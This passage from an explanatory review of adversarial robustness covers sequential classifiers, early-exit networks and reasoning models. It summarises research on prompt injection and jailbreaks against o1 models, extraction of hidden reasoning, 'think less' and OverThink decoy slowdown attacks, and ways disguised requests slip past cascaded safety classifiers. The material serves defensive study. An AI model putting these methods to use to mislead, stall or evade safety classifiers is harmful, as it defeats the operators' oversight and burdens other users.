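| 0% | 80% | 4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 72% | 5 | 11 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 64% | 8 | 28 | 13 |
| 30% | 56% | 20 | 164 | 33 |
| 35% | 52% | 58 | 1,422 | 97 |
| 37.5% | 50% | No lead is enough | – | – |

Near the limit, halving the distance between the share of right votes and 50% roughly quadruples the wait, because the classifier needs twice the lead in votes and the lead grows half as fast. At the 37.5% limit, attacked readings of a stop sign and of a speed-limit sign produce the same stream of votes.

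The designer has to choose the lead before knowing whether anyone will attack, so guarding against attack also slows the classifier on clean inputs. A system built for 30% corruption needs 33 readings on a clean input instead of 6.6. If the designer keeps the lead at 4, the classifier answers sooner but is wrong in 9% of cases at 20% corruption and in 28% at 30% corruption.

These figures apply to an attacker who corrupts readings without seeing them. An attacker who sees each reading first can replace only the correct ones. Corrupting 20% of readings then lowers the share of correct votes to 60%, and the classifier needs 59 readings instead of 28. The limit on corruption falls from 37.5% to 30% of readings.

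### Sequences that never settle

An attacker may also try to keep the classifier from answering at all. If the votes alternate between two classes, neither gets far enough ahead for Wald's test to ever stop. Fauß, Poor and Zoubir (2018), in *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes*, describe this weakness and argue that a robust test must not avoid errors by delaying its decision indefinitely. They designed sequential tests that control the worst-case delay as well as the errors.

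One robust test decides whether successive numbers in a sequence are dependent. It averaged about 75 observations on the least favourable sequences, 64 on ordinary dependent sequences and 35 on ordinary independent ones, with error rates of about 1% on the ordinary sequences. A fixed-length test needs about 75 observations for similar error rates, so the robust test saves time on ordinary data. On an adversarial sequence, it guarantees only that the average wait stays limited. Such a sequence may belong to neither class, in which case neither answer is correct.

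With three or more classes, there is generally no single worst case to design for, because making one class look more like a second can make it look less like a third. The sequential tests of Fauß and colleagues therefore recalculate the worst case after every observation, based on which classes are still likely. In a simulation with three classes, where about a tenth of the probability could change in two of them, the test was right about 99% of the time and needed 25 to 36 observations on average.

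The calculation is demanding, and according to the 2021 overview, these tests are too complex to use beyond small examples. The theory also assumes that the distribution of clean data is known, but nobody knows it for raw sound or images. The theory is easier to apply to a network's outputs, but the designer then has to estimate how far an attack can shift them.

### Overlapping windows at the Large Hadron Collider

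Many systems classify a signal through a sliding window, so consecutive inputs share most of their data. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, tested one such classifier at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Bent crystals in the Large Hadron Collider steer stray particles into an absorber. This effect, called channelling, occurs only within a small range of angles. To find the right angle, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record radiation, and they use a neural network that labels each window of the recording as channelling, no channelling or an unwanted partial effect.

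The attack, white-box PGD, represented the worst noise that the monitors might plausibly record. It could change each value by up to 12% of that monitor's typical variation within the window. Up to 10 percentage points of this change followed a pattern shared by both monitors, because changes in the beam affect both, and up to 2 points could differ between them. Accuracy on 296 test windows was 93.9% without an attack and 79.4% with one. Doubling the limit lowered accuracy under attack to 39.2%. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 86.2% under the original attack, 57.8% with the doubled limit, and 94.3% without an attack.

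An attack on a signal also has to still work after the processing that comes before the network. The CERN system rescales every window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When Fink and colleagues attacked the rescaled data directly, they measured a robust accuracy of only 9.5%. Most of those perturbations either could not have come from a real signal or failed on the complete system. Robust accuracy on the complete system was 76.7%, so attacking the rescaled data had made the classifier look much weaker than it was.

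A single perturbation calculated for a longer stretch of one recording stayed within the same limit and changed the network's answer from channelling to the partial effect across the targeted windows, numbers 190 to 205. Each window shares all but one of its time steps with the next, so most of a perturbation carries over. A stopping rule that waited for ten windows in a row to agree would therefore have accepted the wrong answer. To get independent evidence, the system would have to wait until the whole window had moved past the altered stretch.

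This demonstration used one recording, and the attack could use all of it from the start. Attacking during a scan is harder because the attacker has to choose each change before seeing what comes next. The perturbation also hid the correct angle, an error that forces the operators to repeat the scan. Fink and colleagues say the other main risk is a false detection that ends the scan too early, but they did not test this over successive windows.

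### Are some moments more vulnerable than others?

An attacker who can change very little needs to know where a change will have the most effect. To find out, Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, tested every possible change of one very small kind on a spiking network that recognises 35 spoken commands. The units of a spiking network communicate through brief pulses, so the timing of the pulses can carry information. The network's input is the number of pulses in each of 140 channels during each 5-millisecond time step, for up to a second.

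Dikmen tested all 725,070 possible changes to 100 recordings that moved one count to an adjacent time step in the same channel. The network had classified 84 of the recordings correctly, and for 13 of these at least one change produced a wrong answer. Only 0.7% of all the changes caused such an error, and 93% of those were in five recordings.

The weakness was concentrated in certain recordings, but changes in the early and late thirds of a recording did not differ significantly in how often they altered the answer. An attacker would therefore have to search each recording separately. This can be difficult, since one recording had only one harmful change among 6,941. With an average of 100 tries per recording, gradient-based rankings found 7 or 8 of the 13 vulnerable recordings, about as many as random choice.

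The problem did not show up in average accuracy. A randomly chosen change raised expected accuracy from 84.0% to 84.5%, because it corrected more errors than it caused.

Twelve of the 13 vulnerable recordings were in the quarter of correctly classified recordings where the winning class had the smallest lead. A classifier with a decision threshold would probably take longest to classify these, so its response time could help to identify them. Dikmen's network has no such threshold and adds up its outputs over the whole recording. Making it run for longer by adding empty time steps to the end of recordings changed 3.4% of its answers. The main test used the smallest changes that the input format allows, and an attacker who can move many pulses could probably fool the network on more recordings.

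### Attacks on the first observations

In early classification of time series, the classifier's stopping rule determines when it has enough data, whereas at CERN people decide, and the speech network always uses the whole recording. Designers typically train early classifiers on recordings cut off at different lengths, so that they learn how much accuracy improves with more data.

The rule for when to answer can be a confidence threshold, or it can compare the expected gain in accuracy with the harm from delay. Suppose an error is as bad as 50 seconds of delay, and waiting one more second would lower the chance of error from 5% to 4%. That gain is worth only half a second of delay, so the classifier should answer now.

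Both rules rely on what the classifier has learned from clean recordings. If an attacker supplies a convincing false beginning, confidence rises quickly, the gain from waiting looks small, and the classifier answers before the unaltered data arrive. Huber's guarantee does not cover this attack because it assumes a limit on the share of corrupted data at every moment, and here the attacker controls all of the first observations.

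An attacker needs to forge only a few readings to mislead the sign classifier with a lead of 4. Without an attack, the classifier is wrong in 0.4% of cases. Forging the first reading raises the error to 1.6%, forging the first two raises it to 6.2%, and forging the first three raises it to 25%. After four forged readings, the classifier stops with the wrong answer and never takes the later readings, which would have been clean.

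Each forged reading multiplies the risk of error by about four, at any point before the classifier decides. However, without forgeries, the classifier decides after only 6.6 readings on average, so a late forgery often arrives after the decision. The attacker can avoid this by forging the first readings. In a real signal, some moments carry much more evidence than others, so the attacker also has to consider which observations the classifier relies on most.

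The defender can raise the required lead by one for each forged reading that the classifier should withstand. With a lead of 8, the error rate after four forged readings at the start is again 0.4%, but a decision on clean inputs takes 13 readings instead of the 6.6 needed with a lead of 4. Requiring a minimum number of readings works less well in this example. If the classifier keeps the lead of 4 but has to take at least 10 readings, the same attack succeeds in 12% of cases. With a lead of 6 and no minimum, decisions on clean inputs take about as long, and the attack succeeds in 6% of cases.

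Some systems can also revise an answer. If the classifier that answers at a lead of 4 keeps observing after four forged readings, it needs about 13 clean readings on average to put the right class ahead by 4. The correction helps only if the system has not yet done something irreversible.

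## Does longer reasoning protect a language model that classifies?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It acts as a classifier when it chooses a label for a picture or judges whether a request breaks a rule. Writing the steps takes extra time, which researchers usually measure in tokens (words or parts of words), because each token requires another forward pass and depends on the tokens before it. The model normally ends the reasoning itself, but an operator can also set a limit.

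Written reasoning, like the extra steps in an image network, processes the same input further. Whether it helps probably depends on what the attack leaves intact. A misleading sentence added to a text leaves the original text in place, so careful reasoning can still reach the right answer. An attack that garbles what the language model receives from a picture may leave little to reason from.

### More reasoning against more attacker effort

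In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort. In the main experiments, the model received a mathematics problem and a marked passage, with instructions to ignore the passage. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to obtain a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus 1. The task resembles classification, though not in the usual sense, because the model has to judge whether to follow the passage or ignore it. It is also clear whether an attack worked.

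One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. It succeeded more often with longer passages, but for any fixed length, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes the success rate rose first. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, the attack failed with very little reasoning, succeeded more often with somewhat more, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model at first lacked the computation to carry out the attacker's instructions. A test that covered only short reasoning could therefore make longer reasoning look harmful.

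More reasoning also helped when the attacker planted instructions in a web page, and the attacker's success rate fell to zero in most settings. In a white-box attack, the attacker directly optimised the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Extra reasoning helped against this attack on nearly all tasks, but an attacker with enough unrestricted lists succeeded almost every time.

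Results for harmful requests were mixed. Against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), robustness rose almost steadily as the model reasoned more. But when a second language model could rewrite each request and learn from its failures, the attack succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. They say the rewritten request often no longer had a harmful purpose, so a helpful answer might break no rule, yet the grader still counted it as a success for the attacker. That is plausible, but many other defences have also done well against fixed attacks and badly against adaptive ones.

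Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level and then tried each attack at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

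The average number of attempts needed for a success rose from 11 at the lowest reasoning level to 23 at the highest, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds fell from about 9% to 4%. With 20 successes per level, the standard error is roughly a fifth of each average, so the differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 mean little. The transfer figures probably exaggerate the benefit of longer reasoning, because level 1 faced attacks that had already worked against more reasoning, while level 5 faced attacks that had worked against less. Having to make about twice as many attempts does not stop a determined attacker.

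### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated this kind of test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its limit, the software ended the reasoning and prompted the model for its final answer. If a model stopped early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

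Longer reasoning made the final answers more robust when the model had a clear rule to follow. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate in protecting a secret in its instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. Extra reasoning made almost no difference for harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

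Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning text instead of the final answer, and the trend reversed. With planted instructions, the share of cases where R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning contained nothing malicious fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Robustness against leaking the secret fell by roughly 60%. For harmful requests, robustness fell by between 20% and 40% across models.

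A simple calculation explains the direction. If every token carries at least a risk r of revealing something harmful, then

chance of at least one leak in L tokens ≥ 1 − (1 − r)^L

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 risk of leaking a secret at each token, the chance of a leak is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Later steps can't undo a leak, but when a model classifies by vote, later readings can outweigh a mistaken one.

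A model may repeat a planted instruction in its reasoning and then reject it. Wu and colleagues accept that this is of little practical concern if the attacker only wants to change the answer. But leaked secrets and dangerous instructions are a real problem wherever users can read the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning does not fully protect against this. In a public competition, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from both o1 models at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

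Hidden reasoning can also cause harm if the model can use outside software before it answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could send commands while reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the rate at which Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe commands fell from 100% to about 87%. The models could not actually send commands, so the test shows only that the risk is plausible.

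### Why attacked pictures are harder

Zaremba and colleagues also tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard by changing pixel values by up to 16 on a scale of 255. Those researchers had developed the changes using other networks, so the attack on o1-v was a black-box attack. More reasoning improved accuracy on both the altered photographs and the originals. But McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%.

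McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation protects a model more when the components of the attacked data resemble its training data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). If it is correct, adversarial training should make later reasoning more useful. To test this on Attack-Bard, they asked models either to label an image immediately or to describe it in writing first. The first three models in the table chose from 30 labels and the last two from 1,000.

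| Model | Adversarial training | Attacked: immediate → reasoned (%) | Clean: immediate → reasoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0 → 44.5 | 69.5 → 82.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0 → 65.5 | 61.5 → 71.0 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0 → 73.0 | 62.0 → 72.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 27.0 → 27.5 | 63.5 → 68.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 13.0 → 18.0 | 57.0 → 67.5 |

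Only the two adversarially trained models gained significantly on attacked images by the strict 1% standard that McDonald and colleagues used. But LLaVA-v1.5 also gained 6.5 points, and with 200 images, the difference between that and a 9.5-point gain could easily be chance. Delta2 was as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones, which suggests a simpler explanation for its gain. Training had already kept the average evidence favoring the correct answer, so the attack barely affected the model and reasoning brought its ordinary benefit.

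McDonald and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning helps when the damage occurs before the reasoning begins. They had the LLaVA models describe attacked photographs and gave the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that never saw the photographs. LLaVA-v1.5 described one photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming. More reasoning did not make Claude more accurate when it worked from LLaVA-v1.5's descriptions.

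They also retrained only the image encoder of a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. The encoder turns the picture into numbers the language model uses. The original model gained little from thousands of tokens of reasoning, while the version with the retrained encoder gained significantly. However, some retrained versions were more accurate on attacked images from the start but improved less with reasoning, which complicates the hypothesis. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible gain.

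Their white-box experiment provides weaker evidence about reasoning. The attacker used PGD to make a model misstate the shape, colour or texture of an object. The extra computation came from repeating a line in the prompt that told the model to trust a written description over the picture. With pixel changes of up to 64 out of 255, five repetitions raised the average number of PGD steps needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. But two thirds of Delta2's gain came from the first copy of the line. In the published example, the description also gives the object's correct shape, so the prompt contained the answer.

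### Do the three papers agree?

The three papers mostly agree about final answers. Zaremba and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that more reasoning helps a model follow a clear rule but does little when people disagree about whether a request breaks the rule. The reversal in open models does not contradict this because it concerns what appears in the reasoning, where a model can leak more even as it gets better at choosing the right answer.

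The RICH is one possible explanation for why reasoning worked better against planted text than against altered pictures. In the mathematics tests, the model could still read the problem, and the instructions identified the passage to ignore. An altered picture may reach the language model as a convincing description of something else, so further reasoning starts from the wrong evidence.

None of this shows how the models would fare against the strongest possible attack. Wu and colleagues used simple attacks that they had not designed for long reasoning. The white-box attacks on the o1 models were adaptive, but Zaremba and colleagues were less confident in the version that kept the attacker's numbers within the normal range.

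### Newer reasoning models

Later tests also show partial protection. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman put pressure on nine leading reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most resisted significantly better than ordinary language models, but misleading suggestions worked against all of them. A defence based on the model's own confidence, which works for ordinary models, failed because long reasoning had made the models overconfident, and random confidence values worked better than the measured ones.

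Reasoning can help when a harmful request is hard to recognise. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on requests whose harmful meaning emerges only when the model combines separate pieces of a long text. More reasoning made the answers safer, but the gains diminished as reasoning used more compute, and some answers were still unsafe at higher effort. This differs from the flat results for ordinary harmful requests, which the model can usually recognise at once.

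*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Under the same perturbations, its measure of alignment failure rose to 20.8% with 2,048 tokens of reasoning and 33.1% with 4,096. Perhaps the perturbations disrupted the reasoning, so that errors built up from step to step. Because this conflicts with the other results, a longer reasoning limit is not a safe default until someone has tested it with the particular model and attack.

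### Does a safety classifier need to reason?

Companies often screen requests and answers with a separate safety classifier, or guardrail, which must be fast enough to check all of them. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two versions of the same 1.24-billion-parameter language model on the same examples, one to write out its reasoning before the verdict and the other to give only the verdict. Their F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms, were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A smaller network that reads the text in a single pass scored 82.90.

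When Na sampled the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Most of the guardrail's errors must therefore be the same each time, so voting cannot remove them. Reasoning also made it harder to set a useful threshold, because the reasoning guardrail's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 10.1% of harmful cases, while the single-pass network caught 44.8%.

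Na estimates that the single-pass network needs about 100 times less computation, but this counts each written token as another full reading of the input. Systems normally store and reuse earlier results, so the saving is probably much smaller. The delay is harder to avoid because the tokens must still be generated one after another, and Na warns that a robot's guardrail could miss its deadline. The robustness tests used mislabelled training examples, not adaptive attacks, so reasoning might still help against an attacker.

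*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) argues that longer reasoning protects a classifier, and tries to keep that protection without the delay. Its guardrail does its intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of text, which makes it 12.9 times faster than one that writes its reasoning, reportedly without losing robustness. However, *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that compressed reasoning does not automatically correct errors as well as a longer written chain, which gives the model more chances to reconsider an early misleading signal.

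### Sending only doubtful cases to a slower model

A two-stage classifier checks every input with a fast model and passes only the doubtful ones to a slower model. If the fast model costs c₁ per input, the slow one costs c₂, and a share p of inputs goes on to the second stage, then

average cost = c₁ + p · c₂

Using two stages takes less computation than always using the slow model as long as p is below 1 − c₁/c₂. In the cybersecurity tasks of *CT0* (2026), the fast decision took 6% to 10% as much computation as a written answer, so two stages would use less even if more than 80% of cases went on to the slow model.

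Anthropic has tested such a system on a large scale. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four safety systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers tried to find jailbreaks. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures found | Refusals in ordinary use |
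|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the first two-stage system, the fast classifier uses about a third as much compute as the slow one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the system uses on average about 43% of the compute needed to run the slow classifier on everything. The final system replaces the fast classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the protected model has already produced. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which explains why compute use fell by a further factor of eight.

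The probe is itself a step-by-step classifier. It scores each token as the protected model writes its answer, keeps a moving average of the scores, and sends the case to the second stage when the average passes a threshold. The averaging prevents one odd token from triggering an alarm. The final score for those cases combines the probe and the slower classifier with nearly equal weight.

The second cascade's cost savings are much clearer than any gain in robustness over the first. At the first cascade's failure rate, testers would have found about 1.7 serious failures in the second's 198,000 attempts, so finding one is not surprising. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Still, the results suggest that sending only a small share of traffic to the slower classifier need not weaken protection.

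A system with a low average cost can still have long delays. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) measured two-stage systems that score students' work, in which the small model passes low-confidence cases to the second stage. The table gives the median and 95th-percentile response times in seconds.

| Model family | Small model only | Large model only | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
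| Claude | 2.0 / 2.9 | 5.3 / 14.8 | 2.1 / 8.2 |
| GPT | 0.7 / 1.2 | 3.4 / 11.2 | 1.2 / 10.5 |
| Gemini | 1.5 / 2.1 | 9.1 / 36.2 | 1.6 / 14.4 |

The typical case was much faster than with the large model alone, but in the GPT system the slowest 5% of cases took almost as long. Safety classifiers that don't write out reasoning can be far faster. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), the first stage takes 39 milliseconds on average, and the second adds 22 plus transfer time. A request goes to the second stage if the first stage's confidence is below 70%.

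Such a threshold doesn't protect against an attack that makes the fast model confident in the wrong answer, because the request never reaches the slow model. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes how the operator can widen the range of scores that count as doubtful. With a band from 0.10 to 0.20 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, a disguised request that scores 0.05 passes unchecked. A band from 0 to 0.30 would send it to the slow model, along with every harmless request with a low score, and the slow model would then account for most of the running time.

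## Can an attacker target the response time itself?

A two-stage classifier is fast only while its fast model can classify most inputs with confidence. An attacker who lowers that confidence on every input can send them all to the slow model, causing delay without causing any wrong answers. Any classifier whose stopping time depends on the input has this weakness. An attacker may also want to make the classifier answer too early, before it has enough evidence to avoid an error.

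In the stop-sign example, the wait is longest when the readings favour neither class. With p = 0.5, the classifier needs k² readings on average, compared with about k/0.6 on a clean sign. The attacker can therefore slow it down by a factor of about 0.6k, which is 2.4 for a lead of 4 and 7.2 for a lead of 12. Raising the threshold to prevent errors also increases the delay an attacker can cause.

### Keeping a network from using its early exits

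An early-exit network skips its remaining layers once its confidence at an exit reaches a threshold. Typical images exit earlier than unusual ones, so the network saves computation on average.

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) designed DeepSloth, an attack that removes this saving. They tested it on early-exit versions of three standard image networks, VGG16 (14 exits), ResNet-56 (27) and MobileNet (14). They also tested it on MSDNet (6 exits), which was designed for early exits. The images came from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

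They measured the benefit of early exits by plotting the share of images that had left the network against the share of the full computation used so far. The area under this curve is the network's efficacy, which is close to 1 if nearly all images leave immediately and 0 if they all pass through every layer.

Ordinary attacks often make such a network faster. A version of PGD that attacks all exits together cut ResNet-56's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 1%, while its efficacy rose from 0.52 to 0.82. The exits were confident in wrong answers, so the network stopped sooner.

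DeepSloth also uses PGD steps, but it pushes every exit towards equal confidence in all classes. With ten classes, that is 10% each, far below any useful threshold. The table shows the results with pixel changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with exit thresholds that reduce accuracy by at most 5% of the network's best.

| Network | Images | Efficacy, clean → attacked | Accuracy, clean → attacked (%) |
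|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 → 0.06 | 85 → 17 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 88 → 13 |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 → 0.01 | 87 → 12 |
| MSDNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 → 0.06 | 55 → 7 |
| VGG16 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 → 0.00 | 57 → 2 |
| MobileNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 → 0.02 | 57 → 6 |

The attack removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of early exits, and the networks used all their layers on almost every image. It also reduced accuracy so much that they got most images wrong, although it was not designed to cause errors. The errors presumably occurred because the later layers received features that the attack had already disturbed.

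An attacker can also cause delay without errors. When Hong and colleagues made the attack slightly favour the correct class, VGG16 kept 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an efficacy of only 0.02. An operator who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the delay.

These were white-box attacks with a separate perturbation for each image. A single perturbation for all images was much weaker and lowered VGG16's efficacy on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.62. In a black-box test, perturbations prepared on a network trained on a different collection of photographs lowered efficacy to 0.63.

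### When the later layers run in the cloud

Early exits save the most time when a small device runs the first layers and sends only the images it can't classify confidently to the cloud. Hong and colleagues estimated that sending an image to the cloud adds about 11 milliseconds. When they split MSDNet at its first exit, the device sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images to the cloud without an attack, for average delays of 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent 96% and 99.97%, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds on both datasets.

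Hong and colleagues describe this as a 1.5- to 5-fold amplification of the delay. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, note that this figure compares the added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image. Relative to clean images, the delay increased about 22-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet. The relative increase was larger on CIFAR-10 because the early exit had saved more time there.

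The delay can also spread to other users. Gu and colleagues describe a newer attack, GateDrain, that raised the share of images a device sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, roughly doubling the cloud's workload. When the cloud service was already near capacity, the extra work created a queue. In the main simulation, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests grew about tenfold.

### Adversarial training protects accuracy better than speed

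Hong and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD. The trained model's accuracy was 70% under DeepSloth and 72% on clean images. Training raised its efficacy under DeepSloth from 0.01 to 0.33 but lowered its efficacy on clean images from 0.77 to 0.61, so the attack still cut efficacy by almost half.

The difference makes sense because an attacker has to make another class score higher than the correct one to cause a wrong answer, but only has to keep confidence below the exit threshold to cause a delay. Adversarial training can keep the correct class ahead without making its lead large enough for an early exit.

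Training on DeepSloth images did better, with an efficacy of 0.74 on clean images and 0.44 under attack. But accuracy fell to 14% under a PGD attack on all the exits together, compared with 35% for the best PGD-trained network.

Adversarial training has had mixed results against slowdown attacks on text models. Gu and colleagues describe a form of it that almost completely removed the slowdown in early-exit versions of the language model BERT but lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points. In another study they cite, adversarial training failed against slowdown attacks on early-exit language models.

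### Making a reasoning model answer too soon

If longer reasoning protects a model, as it did in many of the o1 tests, an attacker can try to make it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "think less" attack. They took a prompt with 64 examples of the wrong behaviour, enough to mislead the models when they reasoned only briefly, and added text that discouraged reasoning. The attack shortened o1-mini's reasoning considerably and made the model easier to mislead. It had much less effect on o1-preview, though other wording might work better.

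Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. That monitor would miss most of the other attacks in their study, because they left the reasoning about the same length or made it longer.

### Drawing a model into long reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could lure a model into long, unproductive reasoning, which they call "nerd sniping". At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of median length. This doesn't show that long reasoning caused the errors, because confusing prompts may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, just as weak evidence makes a step-by-step classifier slow and unreliable.

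In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that deliberately slow a model down. They hid a decoy problem in text that the model had to read, such as a web page, and told the model to use the solution to decide a trivial detail of its answer. The most effective decoys had many small steps that the model could check and redo. In a comparison of three models, a Sudoku took about 21,000 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad took about 9,000.

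The table shows six of the nine models in the main test. The short reading questions have answers in a given passage. The murder mysteries are closer to classification because the model has to identify the culprit.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, reading questions | Reasoning tokens, murder mysteries | Accuracy, murder mysteries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 → 7,440 | 1,300 → 7,710 | 74 → 72 |
| o3-mini | 140 → 4,900 | 650 → 4,920 | 60 → 50 |
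| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 | 1,030 → 5,770 | 80 → 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 | 1,180 → 5,680 | 58 → 66 |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 | 670 → 1,810 | 80 → 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 → 4,450 | 380 → 710 | 58 → 52 |

The largest increase was 46-fold, for o1 on the reading questions, and all its answers were still correct. On the murder mysteries, accuracy fell for eight of the nine models, although Kumar and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves accuracy. The test seems to have used only about 50 stories, so the change for any one model is weak evidence, but the decoys probably caused some errors as well as delay.

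Newer models don't appear to resist the attack. On a set of factual questions, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, while Claude 3.7 used 1,710. Kumar and colleagues argue that models are becoming more vulnerable. GPT-5 did use more tokens than the older o3-mini on the factual questions, but it used fewer on the reading questions.

In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), the attacker writes the whole prompt instead of hiding a problem in other text. The attack made ten models produce an average of 18,759 tokens, which Gu and colleagues put at 6 to 7 times the normal amount. When it worked, the model kept generating text until it neared its output limit. Nemotron averaged 32,530 tokens with little variation, which would take more than five minutes at 100 tokens per second. But when Kumar and colleagues tested ReasoningBomb on o1, it increased reasoning by only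 about 12%, so the effect depends heavily on the model and the setting.

Safety classifiers that reason are vulnerable too. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made guardrails write 13 to 63 times as many tokens and take up to 148 times as long. A single poisoned document could also delay other AI agents that used the same guardrail.

### Time limits and the errors they bring back

A hard cap on response time is the most direct defence against delay. It applies to every input, so an attacker can't evade it by making the attack harder to detect. When an attack like ReasoningBomb pushes the output almost to its limit, halving that limit roughly halves the delay.

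The software that runs the model has to enforce the cap. Gu and colleagues note that the model may not follow an instruction to reason briefly, and a malicious user may remove it. One training method they describe shortened reasoning from 741 to 225 tokens on school mathematics problems, with almost no loss of accuracy. But training doesn't guarantee a maximum length under attack.

However, a cap also stops the classifier from taking the extra time that protects it from errors. Suppose the sign classifier waits for a lead of 12 but must answer within 25 readings, choosing whichever class is ahead if time runs out. On clean signs, it is still wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Under an attack that lowers p to 0.6, the cap raises the error from 0.8% to 15%. A classifier that waits only for a lead of 4 has an error of 16.5% and needs just 13 readings on average, so the cap removes nearly all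 the protection that the higher threshold gave.

Capping reasoning involves the same choice. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, QwQ-32B followed planted instructions much more often when its reasoning was cut short. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the user's question alone, so that a decoy in a web page cannot raise it. This works only if the system can separate trusted from untrusted input. An image classifier usually can't, because the attacker may have altered the image that determines how long it needs.

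Setting a minimum response time to prevent hasty answers helps only if the later evidence is better. When PGD attacked all of ResNet-56's exits together, waiting for a later exit would probably have given the same wrong answer more slowly. An operator can force a reasoning model to continue when it would otherwise stop. That might counter a "think less" attack, but the extra reasoning could be unproductive.

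### Alarms and safe defaults

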